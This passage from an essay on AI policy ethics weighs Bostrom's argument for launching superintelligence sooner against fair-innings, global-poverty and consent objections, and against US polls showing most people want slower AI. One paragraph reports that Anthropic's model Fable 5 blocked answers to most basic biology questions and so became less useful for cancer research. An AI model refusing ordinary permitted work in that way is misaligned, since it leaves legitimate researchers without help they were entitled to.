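He rejects the second answer with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a genetic disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to favour the 10-year-old just for having lived less so far, since both face the same total lifespan.

This makes total lifespan look like a better measure. Bostrom thinks that in rich countries, people around 80 have the shortest expected total lives. Centenarians have already lived longer than that, and children will benefit from decades of medical progress. Giving priority to people with shorter lives would therefore favour the old, which would support an earlier launch. In poor countries, high infant mortality complicates the pattern.

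However, this ranks people by how long they would live without superintelligence. If we rank them by how long they actually live, the worst-off are the children who die in a failed launch. A ten-year-old killed in a catastrophe gets 70 fewer years of life than an 80-year-old who dies of heart disease during a delay. A prioritarian who cares about how people's lives turn out, and not only about their prospects, has a strong reason to wait.

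The last answer in the table is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that a life is complete after about seventy years and further years add little. On this view, success is worth less because very long lives are worth less. The young also have the most to lose, since a failed launch could stop them from reaching seventy, which the old have already done.

Bostrom rejects the full cup view partly because he suspects it confuses age with the illness, loneliness and dependence that now come with it. If medicine restored people to youthful health, along with their friends and families, it's hard to see why their lives should stop being valuable at seventy. This reply would be much weaker if AI only prolonged frail old age.

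His other reason is a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, and those still alive a year later would give up even less. These patients clearly valued their time, but the study compared time with health, not an old person's year with a young person's, so we can't infer from it who should get priority. The result is also in some tension with Bostrom's assumption that life after a launch might be twice as good. For someone who would trade away no more than one month in twelve, excellent health makes a year at most about 9 percent better, so the rest of the improvement would have to come from something else, such as wealth.

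Bostrom is probably right that a life doesn't lose its value at seventy, but his objections don't refute a weaker principle, which bioethicists call "fair innings". On this view, an 80-year-old's next twenty years could be wonderful, but people who have not yet had a normal lifespan have a stronger claim to more life. Someone who holds this view can want a cure for ageing and still refuse to risk children's lives to get it sooner.

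### Whether the benefits would reach the poor

The argument for giving the poor priority depends on the cures reaching them, and experience gives reason to doubt that they would. A mixture of salts, sugar and clean water prevents most deaths from diarrhoea and costs well under a dollar, yet fewer than half of the world's children with diarrhoea receive it.

The usual reply is that abundance lowers prices, as with HIV drugs. In 2000, a year's treatment cost over $10,000 per patient. Generic manufacturers eventually brought this below $100, and donors paid for much of the treatment in poor countries. Around 30 million people now take the drugs. AI could lower costs further by automating factories, and could give medical advice in villages without a doctor.

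But effective combinations of these drugs had been available in rich countries since 1996, and most African patients who needed them waited about a decade or died first. That delay is longer than many of the AI slowdowns being discussed. For a poor patient, a programme that gets new drugs to Africa within two years instead of ten could matter more than launching superintelligence three years sooner.

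People who never receive the benefits of advanced AI would gain nothing from faster development but would still share the risk of catastrophe. For them, giving priority to the worse off is a reason to slow down. Bostrom's argument is therefore more convincing for the old and sick in rich countries, who could expect to get the treatments, than for the world's poorest people.

### Consent to a risk that everyone shares

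According to the objection from consent, a company that launches a dangerous system forces its risk on everyone, including people who would have refused. A dying patient may agree to an experimental operation because only the patient bears the risk, but that patient can't agree to the launch of superintelligence on behalf of eight billion people.

Accelerationists can answer that a slowdown also imposes a risk on people without their consent. A terminally ill patient never agreed to wait three years for advanced AI, and waiting is far more dangerous for that patient than the launch. A rule requiring everyone's consent would therefore prohibit both launching and delaying.

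The two cases still differ, even if we set aside the distinction between killing and letting die. A slowdown leaves the survivors free to change their minds. Society can also help the people a slowdown harms, which it could not do for the victims of an extinction. For example, it could exempt safe medical tools, pay for more trials or give dying patients earlier access to experimental drugs.

Häggström proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before a launch. This would protect people from a reckless company without requiring unanimity, but majorities can be unfair to the sick. Suppose our 100 people vote on a three-year delay that lowers the risk of catastrophe by only 0.1 percentage points. The 93 healthy people each gain slightly and could vote for it out of self-interest. On average, the delay would give the long life to 0.07 more of them and to 1.4 fewer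 of the seven sick people. A fair decision would have to consider how much each person stands to lose as well as how many people are on each side.

Voting also leaves out children, who are roughly 30 percent of the world's population and have the most to gain from a safer launch. Parents could speak for them, but may also be worrying about their own health or that of the children's grandparents.

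### A patient who wants AI to slow down

Emma Pierson, an AI professor, has strong personal reasons to want a cure for cancer soon. In her June 2026 Atlantic essay, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she describes learning at 20 that she carries a mutation that greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Her mother, who has the same mutation, developed breast cancer at 45. Pierson, now 35, had her ovaries removed a few weeks before writing the essay. By the time carriers are 40, she writes, their risk of breast cancer is one in four.

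Pierson hopes for delays, although Amodei, her former mentor, suggested in a 2024 essay that AI might reduce cancer mortality by 95 percent. She doubts that a cure is close, because AI learns fastest where it can experiment freely and generate unlimited data, as in chess. Researchers can't experiment freely on cancer patients. She also thinks scientists haven't made full use of the AI they already have.

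She would welcome more powerful AI if its only effect were to cure cancer, but she worries about everything else it would do. She cites the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5 as an example of how unprepared institutions are. Anthropic feared that people might use the model to make biological weapons, so it blocked answers to most basic questions about biology. This made the model less useful for cancer research than weaker models. Days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down entirely.

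The essay's title makes her choice sound like a greater sacrifice than she believes it is. She doesn't expect a cure soon, so she doesn't think she would lose much from a delay. Someone who shared Amodei's optimism about medicine would find the same choice much harder.

Andreessen's charge that any deceleration of AI will cause deaths also applies to Pierson's hope. Her willingness to accept the danger is a good answer for her own life, but she can't accept it for other patients. A woman whose breast cancer has already spread may have no operation that would help her, and may want every possible chance of a cure. Pierson's essay shows that someone with a great deal to gain from faster medical progress can still reasonably want AI to slow down, but not that most patients agree with her.

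### How fast the public wants AI to advance

Surveys give some idea of what Americans in general want. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 US adults. One question, printed in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI Questionnaire* (2026), began "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing" and offered a choice of answers. In late September, after Amodei had called for a slowdown, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC put a similar question to 2,140 adults, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast, a new AP-NORC poll finds* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports the answers.

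Other surveys described a choice. A Harris poll covered in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) mentioned delayed breakthroughs, and Gallup asked about slower development in return for safety rules. For *AI Toplines* (2026), AIPI, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters in June to choose between policies.

| Survey | Choice | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gottfried and colleagues | AI is advancing too quickly, at about the right pace or too slowly | 63%, 19% and 2% (16% not sure) |
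| Ortutay and Sanders | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| Axios | Companies should create AI slowly and get it right, even if that delays breakthroughs, or quickly despite mistakes | 77% and 23% |
| Gallup | Keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first even with fewer rules | 80% and 9% (11% unsure) |
| AIPI | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% and 17% (19% not sure) |
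| AIPI | The same ban, or mandatory safety measures | 21% and 66% (13% not sure) |

Very few Americans want AI to go faster. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that majorities of both parties in the September poll thought AI was developing too quickly, with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans holding that view. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) gives a higher overall figure of 71 percent, from an Economist/YouGov poll in May.

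It's much less clear that Americans want a halt. In AIPI's poll, support for a temporary ban fell from 63 to 21 percent when the alternative was mandatory safety measures rather than no regulation. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly may be worried about jobs or privacy rather than extinction. Ortutay and Sanders quote a 58-year-old truck driver whose main concern is that self-driving trucks will replace him.

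Doubt about AI's medical value doesn't seem to be why Americans want slower progress. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March about AI's likely impact on 13 areas over the next ten years. Medical research was the only area where more people expected good than harm, by 57 to 16 percent. People aged 65 and over were more hopeful about it than people under 30, by 63 to 43 percent.

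Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) finds that between 61 and 65 percent of every age group think AI is advancing too quickly. That includes older people, who would be the keenest on speed if they followed the narrow self-interest in Bostrom's argument. Bostrom gives several reasons why people's stated preferences might not match their interests, such as caring about their grandchildren or thinking AI more dangerous than he does. Older people may also expect AI to bring better drugs but not a cure for ageing, in which case waiting could be in their own interest.

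None of these questions quantifies the risk of catastrophe or mentions people who would die while waiting. Respondents could take "breakthroughs" to mean a cure for cancer or a better phone. To find out whether people would accept a three-year delay, a pollster would have to describe both dangers, survey enough seriously ill people, and include respondents outside the United States, where about 96 percent of the people who would share the risk live.
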